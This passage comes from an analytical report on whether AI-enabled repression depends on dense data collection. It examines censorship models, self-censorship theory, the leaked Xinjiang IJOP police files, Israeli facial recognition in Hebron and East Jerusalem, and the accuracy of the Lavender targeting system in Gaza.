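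This also explains why data from freer countries helps. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that governments with little subversive material on their own internet can gather it from democracies. This may matter more now that censors are adopting general-purpose language models, which learn from many countries' text before anyone adapts them to censorship. Law is more doubtful that foreign data helps, because people inside China use different puns and coded phrases from Chinese speakers abroad. Foreign workers paid to label or produce examples often lack the cultural knowledge to recognise these phrases. Platforms therefore still use human censors for ambiguous posts.

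Law's own opening story suggests that those human censors can fill a gap quickly. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms spiked, and then officials suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that his private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. Nobody could have had years of training examples about this, so someone probably just added the phrase to a list of blocked terms. A crisis with hundreds of new slogans a day would be harder to manage this way.

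It is less clear how much of this applies to targeting people rather than censoring posts. People can easily leave a sentence unwritten, but they can't easily stop phoning family or travelling to work, so self-censorship should affect call logs and location records less than posts. But the shortage of examples may be worse for targeting people. Truex raises the possibility that China has too few dissidents for surveillance systems to learn to recognise them. In the population of one million, police who had already caught 30 of the 100 threats would have only 30 examples, none of them from the 70 they had missed.

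Software trained on such a list learns the patterns of past police work. Pluralistic recounts how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave PredPol, a predictive policing product, 2010 drug arrests from Oakland, California, and used it to predict where drug use would occur in 2011. It selected a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although survey data indicated that drug use was spread across the city. When they simulated sending police to the predicted locations and adding the new arrests to the data, the software's confidence in its predictions increased. A political police force that keeps searching the same minority could create the same feedback loop and take the growing number of arrests as proof that the system works.

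Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma" is the idea that repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this idea with a formal model in which heavy repression also makes the ruler's popularity unclear to the opposition. People who can't tell how many others share their views may be less willing to risk acting first.

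### Who goes quiet

The authoritarian data problem would matter less if the people who hide were a random sample of the discontented. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model who hides and who doesn't. Each person has a level of dissent δ that they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a boldness β, which measures how much they care about expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The authority tolerates dissent up to a level τ, punishes with severity ψ, and conducts surveillance at a level ν between 0 and 1. It notices an act of dissent a with probability

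ν + (1 − ν)a,

so louder acts are easier to notice.

Suppose first that the authority gives everyone it catches the same punishment. A person who wants to go beyond the tolerated level then either drops back to that level or speaks out in full. Only those who are bold enough speak out, and only if their desired dissent is above

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ).

When τ = 0.2, β = 2, ψ = 1 and surveillance is 0.2, people whose desired dissent lies between 0.2 and 0.5 censor themselves, and those above 0.5 speak out. If surveillance rises to 0.6, the upper limit for self-censorship rises to about 0.63, so more people disappear from the record. The people who remain visible are the most committed, and the police could have found them just by listening to them.

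If the punishment grows with the offence, the pattern changes. People with moderate views say what they want, and everyone above a certain point expresses only

½[τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)].

With τ = 0.2, β = 1, ψ = 2 and ν = 0.2, this ceiling is about 0.29. Two equally bold people who would like to express dissent of 0.3 and 0.9 will therefore both express 0.29. Even with a complete archive of their public statements, the police could not tell the mild critic from the would-be revolutionary without some other source, such as an informer or a private message.

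Daymude and colleagues mostly study whether an authority can silence people, which is easier than finding them. If the authority tolerates nothing, notices everything and threatens a severe enough penalty, everybody stays quiet and it never has to punish anyone. A more realistic authority that starts with a moderate policy and adjusts it by trial and error often gets a similar result. But when simulated populations were bold enough and had a moderate desire to dissent, the authority almost never suppressed them and ended up tolerating nearly everything.

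The model leaves out the cost of surveillance, and its main version also leaves out people's influence on one another, so that version can't represent a crowd that grows because others have already joined. People in the model choose what to say based on their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of how much the authority sees, and this detail is very relevant to data density.

### Believing in the cameras

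If people act on what they think the state can see, a government may get much of the benefit of dense data collection without doing it. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time, relied on the same effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the modern version the "panopticon bluff", in which governments and vendors exaggerate what AI can do and citizens censor themselves well beyond what the state can actually monitor.

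There is reasonable evidence that people change their behaviour simply because they believe they are being watched. In June 2013 the press revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which made the public more aware of the agency's capacity without suddenly increasing it. Daymude and colleagues cite research by Jonathon Penney which found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics then dropped significantly and immediately. In a later survey, Penney found that personal legal threats and certainty about government surveillance led to more self-censorship than a law that only told people what was forbidden.

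People can easily give up reading an encyclopedia article, so the Wikipedia result may be weak evidence about committed opponents. Research on Hong Kong, which is closer to politics, found that Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects after the national security law passed. But the law also brought harsher penalties, and the study can't separate fear of being seen from fear of punishment.

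The evidence that surveillance fails to deter dissent comes mainly from protests that happened despite it. In Iran, the authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules, but many women kept breaking the rules. In China, the White Paper protests of November 2022 spread to several cities despite the country's cameras and censors. Carrozza and colleagues list land seizures, unpaid wages and local corruption among the causes of other protests in China.

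These cases show that surveillance doesn't deter everyone. They can't be used to estimate how many protests fear prevented, because a protest that never happens leaves little trace. Comparing places before and after they acquire the technology is a better test, and Chinese procurement data suggest that police purchases of AI did reduce later unrest. The model of Daymude and colleagues fits both findings, because in it greater surveillance silences people in the middle while the boldest keep dissenting.

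Deterrence also makes it harder to predict future targeting from the number of cameras. A camera can frighten people even if it is not connected to a database, and a few well-publicised arrests can make the whole network seem more capable than it is. A city with many cameras might therefore have few arrests because the cameras deterred people from opposing the government, or because the government had no interest in political targeting. Camera counts and arrest figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

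A bluff of this kind can also fail suddenly. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people who falsely profess loyalty mislead their rulers about how discontented they are, and that fear can turn into anger once citizens see the system make mistakes. They point to Iran again, where millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026 despite the cameras. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, which did not require it to predict who would protest. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

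## Leaked files and police software from Xinjiang

Files leaked since 2018 show in unusual detail how police in Xinjiang tried to pick people out in advance. Each leak covers a different stage, from the form an officer fills in at someone's door to the weekly count of people sent to camps.

### A driver stops for petrol

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The researchers could not log in, so they saw no real people's data. But the code contained forms, menus and alerts that show what information officers have to collect and whom the system sends them to investigate.

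Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read number plates and made drivers swipe their ID cards, so the IJOP can compare the buyer with the car's registered owner. If a farmer buys petrol for a car he has borrowed from his brother, the system detects the mismatch and alerts an officer. The alert includes when and how often the farmer has bought petrol.

The officer has to find out why the names differ, pick a reason from a menu, and report whether the matter seems suspicious enough to investigate further. On a similar form, borrowing a relative's car counts as a reason not to check again. Other forms require much more data, such as the resident's height, blood type and political affiliation on a home visit. Some investigations also require bank details, relatives' ID numbers, and any use of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The system files all this under the resident's national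 ID number. Supervisors can monitor officials too, because the system records an officer's location when he submits a report and scores officials on how well they complete their tasks.

If the officer decides that the farmer is suspicious, the farmer's relatives may also come under suspicion. The app's categories of "problematic" people include relatives of anyone the IJOP monitors and even of anyone who has opened a new phone account. When the farmer next reaches a checkpoint, the equipment may identify him by his ID card, face or phone. Some checkpoints collect the phone's hardware number without his knowledge. The officers then see an instruction to collect information, hold him for questioning, or arrest him immediately.

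Residents often learn they are on a list only when a machine flags them. Alim, a former resident whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, moved around freely for a week after police released him from detention. Then an orange alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall. When he objected, an officer told him, "They update the list every day."

ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes a similar alarm. Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set it off at a mall in 2019 when she scanned her ID and looked into the camera. Outside her own police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten her ID and acted like a wealthy student from China's Han majority who couldn't be bothered with face scans. Even at checkpoints with face recognition, the guards' idea of what a Muslim looks like could affect whom they made use it.

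### Simple rules and learned models

The software could do everything in the farmer's story without being trained to recognize dissidents. The petrol alert compares two ID numbers, and a flag for staying abroad too long compares two dates. The flag for "unusual" electricity use needs an estimate of normal use, which could come from a trained model or a simple average, but the app's code doesn't show which.

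Simple rules can still produce long lists. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, secret Chinese documents that include four June 2017 bulletins about the IJOP. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) counts 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts at least three times with the same ID card since September 2015. A programmer could write that search in a few lines of code. The bulletin ordered local officials to review each of these people and report any detentions within three days.

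Machine learning has a clearer role in recognising faces and number plates. The Intercept's *Revealed*, an investigation of a leaked police database from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, includes a screenshot of a face search. The software proposed five matches and rated the top one 95.58% likely to be correct. The instructions with it were to arrest the man immediately if it was him, and otherwise to collect information. A learned model produced the percentage, but the man was to be arrested because officials had already put him on a list under a policy of keeping dangerous ideas from abroad out of Xinjiang.

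Experts disagree about how much more the central system does. James Mulvenon, a defence contractor who examined the China Cables, told ICIJ that the IJOP is a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgment with AI. Human Rights Watch considered it less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, and could not tell whether the central system used more advanced methods. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who reviewed the Ürümqi files, saw signs that machine learning was growing, but his main example was face recognition.

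The bulletins describe something like a score. Officials were to decide how harshly to treat each person by weighing the tags the IJOP had attached to them, and people with several tags could expect harsher treatment. Adding up tags does not require AI, although a trained model could have supplied some of them. The leaks are therefore good evidence that AI helped the police identify people, but much weaker evidence that it predicted anyone's disposition.

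### How much the police recorded

In February 2019 a Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a face-recognition company in Shenzhen. According to the South China Morning Post's *China data leak exposes vast hi-tech surveillance operation in Xinjiang*, the database held records on more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang and about 6.7 million location points collected in 24 hours.

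That is fewer than three points per person per day. Someone reading the file might learn that a man had passed a mosque in the morning and a hotel in the evening, but nothing about the hours between. The average also hides differences between people, since walking past the same camera ten times adds ten points and staying at home adds none. But every point carried an ID number, so unlike the observers in the anonymity experiments, the police would not need to work out whose trace it was.

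The network needed surprisingly few devices. Packet Storm's *Chinese facial recognition company left database of people's locations exposed* counts 1,039, or about 0.4 for every 1,000 people in the database. Each device logged someone every 13 seconds on average, presumably because SenseNets' clients had put them in busy places. Xinjiang had many other cameras, but judging this network by its sensor density would have badly underestimated how much it recorded.

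Gevers also published the ethnic make-up of the database, which The Hindu reported as 54.9% Han, 28.3% Uyghur and 8.3% Kazakh. Most of the people SenseNets tracked were therefore Han, whom the detention campaign largely spared. This rare comparison between people recorded by the same system counts against the idea that dense data is enough for repression. What happened to them seems to have depended far more on their ethnicity than on whether a camera had recorded them. However, this is one company's database, and it is not clear whether it fed the IJOP.

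The records may not have been very reliable. *China data leak exposes mass surveillance across Muslim Xinjiang* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019) reports that the database had been open since July 2018 and that any visitor could alter the entries. EFF, an American digital rights group, had wondered how much of Xinjiang's surveillance was "security theater" meant to frighten people, but concluded from the leak that the tracking was real, even if the engineers were careless.

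The Ürümqi police database is a much richer source. It contains more than 1,600 tables and close to 250 million rows, although at 52 gigabytes it would fit on a cheap memory card. It includes over two million checkpoint stops in two years from the city of 3.5 million and the surrounding area, or little more than half a stop per resident. Police also gathered nearly 11 million text messages in 23 months, about three per resident, which is far short of a complete record of the city's messages.

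These averages make the surveillance look light because the police concentrated it on particular people and places. Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, had 40 police posts, or one for every 750 residents. In one week of April 2018, officers there plugged 2,057 people's phones into a device that copies messages and contacts and searches for banned files. That is equivalent to about 7% of the neighbourhood's population. Other reports record complaints from people whom police had checked three times in one night. The database also has a marker that groups Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts, but none for Han Chinese.

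Some of the data density in Xinjiang came after the decision to target Uyghurs. Police already distrusted Uyghurs, so they searched their phones more often, and each search added data to the police files. Anyone who correlates data density with repression has to allow for this, because repression itself produces a good deal of data.

Xinjiang also had a high density of officers. Zenz and Leibold (2017) estimated that the authorities were setting up about 7,500 "convenience police stations", small street posts like those in Qidaowan. Job advertisements sought about 12 assistant officers for each station, which implies some 90,000 recruits. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* cites a conservative estimate of 478 police and other security positions per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 nationally. That is one for every 209 residents, slightly below the Stasi's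 ratio, and it excludes the paramilitary People's Armed Police. A New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer mentions thousands of checkpoints in the city of Kashgar alone.

### Eleven million phone searches

In the Ürümqi database, Human Rights Watch found a master list of about 50,000 photos, videos and audio files that the police called "violent and terrorist", along with results of searches for them. Police had forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which computes a short code from each file on a phone and looks for the same code on the police list. Changing a file even slightly almost always changes its code, so the app finds exact copies. It does not interpret files or predict what their owners might do.

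Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, about nine per phone. It found listed files on roughly 1,400 phones, or one in 860.

The matches came from about 1,000 different files, and 57% of these were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Human Rights Watch found such material on a much smaller share of the phones, 12% of the 1,400, or about 170. About 42% of the phones held violent or gruesome material, including scenes of killings by drug cartels, 4% held files that called for violence, and 48% held files that the researchers could not identify. A phone could fall into several categories.

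If the 4% figure is accurate, about 56 phones held a call to violence, or one in 21,000 of those searched. Even those owners may have had no violent plans, since people receive and keep such files for many reasons. The problem was the police's list, which included the Quran, rather than the software's error rate, since the software correctly found the listed files.

Searches of nearly everyone's phone may also have found little because people expected them and were deterred from keeping anything risky. Documents in the database mention residents who had switched to older phones to avoid the inconvenience of checks, and others had presumably deleted risky material.

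### What happened to the people flagged

Far more people ended up in camps through the IJOP's looser criteria. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four southern prefectures. The system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious that week, with these results:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
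| Police could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The table has no row for people whom officials investigated and cleared, so any such people must be among the last 419. Officials were supposed to verify each flag before they acted, but that week verification saved almost nobody from some form of control. Excluding the people police couldn't detain, 87% went to a camp or a cell.

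Police could not detain the 5,508 people partly because records fail even in a region this closely watched. According to the bulletin, some people had moved away, some phones were not registered in real names, and some people were using other people's ID cards or, in certain cases, the documents of someone who had died. Officials also found government employees and university students "difficult to handle", which suggests that status protected a few people from the algorithm. The bulletin does not break down the 5,508 by reason, so we don't know how many of the failures were about identity.

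Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) shows the reasons for individual detentions more clearly. It analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, held between mid-2016 and late 2018. Its title describes them as IJOP trainees. The IJOP had flagged most of them over their relationships or communications, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone considered suspicious. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, having too many children, switching off a phone repeatedly, or being "generally untrustworthy". Some entries simply gave being born in the 1980s or later as grounds for distrust.

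The authorities listed terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the detainees. Only about 40 of these people, or one in five, had supposedly downloaded or shared banned material. Most of the others were related to someone who had. The list contains no accusation that anyone in the group committed or planned violence.

The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T lists four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. The caller was her sister, who lived abroad. No officer would have remembered the length of those calls, so phone records probably mattered in her case. But one man's offence was studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Smart cameras didn't record either, so the information must have come from old files, from neighbours, or from him.

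### People did much of the collecting

Cadres who visited homes supplied much of the IJOP's data. Under a programme called "Becoming Family", officials also had to stay regularly in the homes of Turkic Muslims. They could notice a prayer mat or an unenthusiastic answer, which a street camera could not. Police also watched how passionately people took part in weekly flag-raising ceremonies.

People also submitted many worthless reports. The Intercept quotes a notice in which police scolded residents of one district for submitting "filler" to increase the number of reports, including one about children urinating in a lift. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who lived in Kashgar, recalled that groups of ten families had to report someone every week, and that people with nothing to report had to invent something to stay out of the camps. If the IJOP treated such reports as evidence, more reporting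 made its data less reliable.

The officers who checked the system's flags cut corners too. An official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues could not have finished their verification tasks if they had taken them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had just been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. He said they rarely marked anyone as suspicious any more, whereas in the early days such a mark had led straight to custody.

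He dated the main period of arrests from 2016 to mid-2018, but The Intercept found that IJOP notifications to police kept increasing through 2018 and 2019. If denser data drove detention, we would expect arrests to have risen with the notifications. Arrests may have slowed because the police had already detained most of the people they wanted, and the Ürümqi files describe officers struggling to find new violations after the first wave. But this explanation also suggests that political orders and space in the camps determined the size of the campaign, and that police used the flags to find names as needed.

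### Did mass detention need the AI?

The authorities probably didn't need so much data if they just wanted to detain a very large number of Uyghurs. The same official said that local authorities eventually had arrest quotas and "began to arrest people randomly". They took drunkards, people they considered lazy and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. ICIJ cites later reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults.

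A quota that large makes prediction almost pointless. Police who must detain 400 of a village's 1,000 adults can meet the quota even if they rank the villagers badly, because they aren't looking for a rare dissident. They need a register of residents and somewhere to hold the detainees. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War using paper records.

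The IJOP let the authorities search large populations quickly. One China Cables bulletin directed officials to screen almost two million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, for links to terrorist groups. Another identified 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and found that 75 of them were in China. Officials with paper files could hardly have produced those lists in time to use them. But this work depends more on large, well-linked databases than on AI.

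AI may have mattered more for people outside the camps. Human Rights Watch describes the checkpoints and the IJOP as a series of invisible fences, which stop some people at the edge of their home district and let others travel to work. Mao-era officials restricted almost everyone's movement, which badly hurt the economy. A system that recognises individuals lets the police set different limits for each person while most workers move freely. The police have to identify nearly everyone frequently, but they still don't have to predict who will become an opponent.

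A crude system can be very effective at getting people detained when officials are afraid to overrule it. A flag from a computer gave them a reason to detain someone they might otherwise have known to be harmless, and the deadline for reporting back made it risky to object. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf". That seems a fair description of how the authorities advertised it, but it understates the role of the flags in the southern prefectures, where officials acted on so many of them within a week.

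Xinjiang is mixed evidence for the wider claim that AI repression needs dense data collection. The state did collect data densely, but much of it was collected by hand, and the state could have made the cruder arrests without most of it.

### The government's case and the gaps in the files

The Chinese government says its measures prevent terrorism. Riots in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in London said there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang for three years, and that the "vocational education and training centres" had helped achieve this. Officials have also said the technology lets them target criminals "with precision".

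The absence of attacks can't show that the flags were precise, because the police detained so many people that they may well have caught some dangerous ones by chance. The government's own figures are also hard to reconcile with precise flags. A 2019 white paper said that Xinjiang had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. In one week, police in four prefectures sent more people than that to camps after the IJOP flagged them.

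The evidence that the leaks are genuine is strong, although the embassy also called the China Cables "pure fabrication". Mulvenon found that the China Cables matched the format of other classified Chinese documents. Relatives abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list, and a call to the foreign number in Ms. T's entry reached her sister. Nearly all of the file codes on the Ürümqi list also appear in a separate police app that the New York Times had examined.

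These files can mislead even though they are genuine. The Aksu list contains only people whom the authorities detained, so it doesn't show how many of their neighbours made the same phone calls and stayed free. The app dates from November 2017 and shows only what officers see, not how the central system chooses names. ICIJ obtained only four bulletins, all from one month near the start of the campaign, and other weeks may have been quite different. The figures also contain small errors. In the English translation of Bulletin No. 14, the numbers flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total.

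A more basic gap is that none of the files independently records who was actually dangerous, so nobody can calculate the system's false-positive rate from them. The listed reasons were mostly lawful and trivial, which is damning enough, but we can't tell how much better or worse the IJOP did than random selection.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The surveillance has continued, although the more recent evidence is of a different kind. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, an American research group that traces supply chains, describes the IJOP as still processing data from checkpoints, Wi-Fi sensors and biometric collection. C4ADS also studied Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects there. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region.

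Police are also still buying surveillance equipment. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used government and corporate records to trace surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that the study used more than 300,000 procurement records. The "Five Poisons" is the Communist Party's label for groups it regards as existential threats, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. Kondi also found extensive surveillance in Inner Mongolia, although its people are not among the "Five Poisons".

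The IJOP may have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the company behind it built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not determine how the police there use the system, and a contract alone doesn't show that they detain people as police in Xinjiang did.

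Purchasing records show what the police buy, but not how many people a system flags in a week or what officers do about it. The best recent evidence of the results comes from families and human rights monitors. In Amnesty International's *China* (2025), relatives of detainees said they were still looking for answers three years after a major UN report on abuses in the region. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; China* (2026) estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. Many are serving fixed terms, so they would remain in prison even if the police switched off the IJOP.

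## Testimony and field reports from occupied territories

The evidence from Xinjiang came mostly from police computers, while the evidence from territories under military occupation comes mostly from people, including soldiers who used the systems, residents who passed through them and researchers who counted cameras on foot. If dense data collection leads to targeting anywhere, it should do so in these territories, because an occupying army can collect data on residents who have no vote in its elections and little hope of redress in its courts. The main source of data is faces in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, phones in Gaza and, in Russian-occupied Ukraine, whatever officers find when they stop and search people.

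### Faces at the checkpoint

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes three tools that Israeli soldiers use in the West Bank, drawing partly on soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. Wolf Pack is a database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photos, address, relatives, permits and number plates. Soldiers used to get this information by calling an operator in a "war room", which could leave the person they had stopped waiting a very long time. Blue Wolf, a phone app, gives soldiers the same records immediately. At checkpoints in Hebron, Red Wolf photographs people as they enter the turnstiles, looks for a match, and shows the soldier whether to let them through, often before they have taken out an ID card. Amnesty thinks it very likely that the three tools share data, but has no direct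 proof.

Soldiers built much of this collection by hand. In 2019 they summoned residents of H2, the part of Hebron under full Israeli control, to be photographed, and those who refused lost access to their homes. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said Blue Wolf ranked units by how many faces they photographed, with prizes for the winners and a top score of more than 1,000 a week. About 33,000 Palestinians live in H2, so a unit working at that pace without repeats could photograph them all in 33 weeks. If the software at the checkpoint doesn't recognise a face, a soldier can match it to an ID card until the software learns it.

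Red Wolf can harm people it fails to identify. Eyad, who lives near one of the checkpoints, said soldiers can tell a resident that "your name is not in the database" and refuse to let him go home. The risk of being turned away gives residents a strong reason to accept registration.

Surveillance in H2 has to identify people, which is feasible because the area is small and has few entrances. The UN counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints there in 2019, six of them with turnstiles and facial recognition. An activist with the group Youth Against Settlements told Amnesty that about ten of its members can't enter the area and that soldiers throw them out when they recognise them. The army already knew who these members were, so it didn't have to predict who would become an opponent.

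About 800 Israeli settlers also live in H2. They use other roads and don't have to cross the checkpoints, and the databases contain only Palestinians. The authorities decided which of the district's residents to record before any software compared faces, so the density of data about a person in Hebron depends largely on Israeli policy towards that person.

### One or two cameras every five metres

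Amnesty's researchers estimated that they passed one or two cameras every five metres as they walked through occupied East Jerusalem in May 2022. At that rate, the two-kilometre walk from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate, the main Muslim entrance to the Old City, would take someone past 400 to 800 cameras. The researchers also counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside of Checkpoint 56 in Hebron.

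Other counts for Jerusalem are much lower. Who Profits, a research group that Amnesty cites, reported that 400 cameras in the Old City were streaming to a police command centre. The municipality confirmed in 2020 that it had deployed 1,000 cameras, of which only 100 were connected to servers that could analyse the footage. Amnesty's walkers also saw cameras on shops and on buildings that settlers occupy, which may explain part of the gap. In Wadi Hilweh, a section of the Silwan neighbourhood, the researcher Ariel Caine estimated that the number of cameras rose from 60 in 2008 to 243 in 2022. Jawad Siyam, a local activist, put it at over 500 and said the police can get footage from the settlers' guards. The sensor density of the same streets could differ by a factor of ten depending on whether one counts all cameras, only those the police can watch, or only those whose footage software can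 search.

Performance claims are no easier to interpret. In 2015 an Israeli police commander said that Mabat 2000, the Old City's camera network, had a 95% identification rate. But the authorities only began planning to upgrade it for facial recognition in 2017, so his figure probably doesn't apply to the present system.

The timing of the cameras matters more for forecasting than their exact number. Caine found that the cameras spread along with the settlements, and Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians* reports a significant increase in Silwan and Sheikh Jarrah after protests against evictions in 2021. Here, conflict preceded density. The planned settlements would have predicted trouble in Wadi Hilweh better than the 2008 camera count.

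Protest can also get cameras removed. In July 2017, Israel put metal detectors at the entrances to the Al-Aqsa mosque compound after two police officers were killed. Worshippers refused to pass through them and prayed outside. Israel replaced the detectors with smart cameras on 25 July, and the protesters stayed until the authorities took those down too, on 27 July. The protest worked at one very sensitive site, but the number of cameras around Damascus Gate kept growing afterwards.

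In a short public response to Amnesty, the Israeli military said that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Amnesty had avoided contact with Israeli officials during the research to protect its staff and sources, and wrote to the government only on 19 April 2023, shortly before publication. Amnesty's account of Blue Wolf doesn't depend on official confirmation, because the security forces had made an instructional video about the app.

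Israel has since expanded its camera network at home too. In February 2026 Shomrim's *Police Operating 6,600 Cameras in Public Spaces Nationwide* revealed that the police planned to add 5,000 more, including some with facial recognition that no law authorises. In a country of about ten million, 6,600 cameras come to roughly 0.7 per 1,000 residents. This seemingly low national average gives no information about surveillance in H2, where the army runs the checkpoints.

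### A score for nearly everyone in Gaza

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, so before the war it had no checkpoints inside Gaza where it could scan faces. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system that used other records in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system, Lavender, took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

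The officers said the army trained the software on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features these people had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine and gives examples of these features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

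Human Rights Watch identified the likely method as positive unlabeled learning, from a talk in which the head of the unit's AI centre described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both groups, here militants and civilians. This method has only confirmed militants and a large mass of people whose status nobody has checked, some of whom are militants too. The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 when it can work. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with records x is a member, and let c be the share of all members whom the army already knows. If the known members are a random sample of all members, the probability that someone with records x is on the army's list is

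s(x) = c × p(x).

A model can learn s(x) from the data. With c = 0.3, a person whose true probability is 0.9 scores 0.27, and one whose true probability is 0.1 scores 0.03. The scores are too low, but they rank people correctly, and the army needs only the ranking to choose whom to mark.

The assumption about random sampling was probably false in Gaza. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. The known members must therefore have been disproportionately senior, or unusual in some other way that drew the army's attention, and a model trained on them would pick out people who resembled them. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would lead the software to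 rate civilians with similar communication patterns as suspicious.

### What "90 percent" measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names.

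The 90% refers to people on the list, so if it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were false positives. That is about one in 600 of the people in Gaza who weren't militants, a far lower error rate than that of the hypothetical police software, which wrongly flagged one resident in 100. The search was also much easier than a search for dissidents, because the targets were more common. Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at around 30,000 fighters, or more than one resident in 80.

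There are reasons to doubt that the list was this accurate. The smallest is sampling error, which is about three and a half percentage points either way for a sample of 300. A larger one is that the threshold changed. B. said that officers attacked people with lower ratings when they ran short of targets, and that the army at times defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the machine flagged police officers and civil defence staff. If, for example, the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were 90% militants and the next 17,000 were only 60% militants, the whole list would be 76% correct and include 8,800 innocent people, and the original check would not have detected the lower accuracy.

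The total is also suspicious. If 90% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list included about 33,000 militants, the great majority of the fighters Israel believed Hamas and Islamic Jihad had. The army had not known who the junior members were, so it is unlikely to have identified nearly all of them within weeks. It seems more likely that the longest version of the list was less accurate, or that it counted as members many people who did not fight.

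Human review could not correct much of this. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mostly checking that the voice on the phone was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. The check would catch women the software had marked by mistake, but not men.

Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", followed marked people through their phones and alerted an officer when they entered the family home. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a target had given to a son, a brother or a stranger, which put that person and everyone in the house in danger. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

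Demand for targets seems to have determined how the army used the ratings. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and another officer said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This resembles the arrest quotas in Xinjiang, where officials also needed names more than accuracy.

### The military's reply

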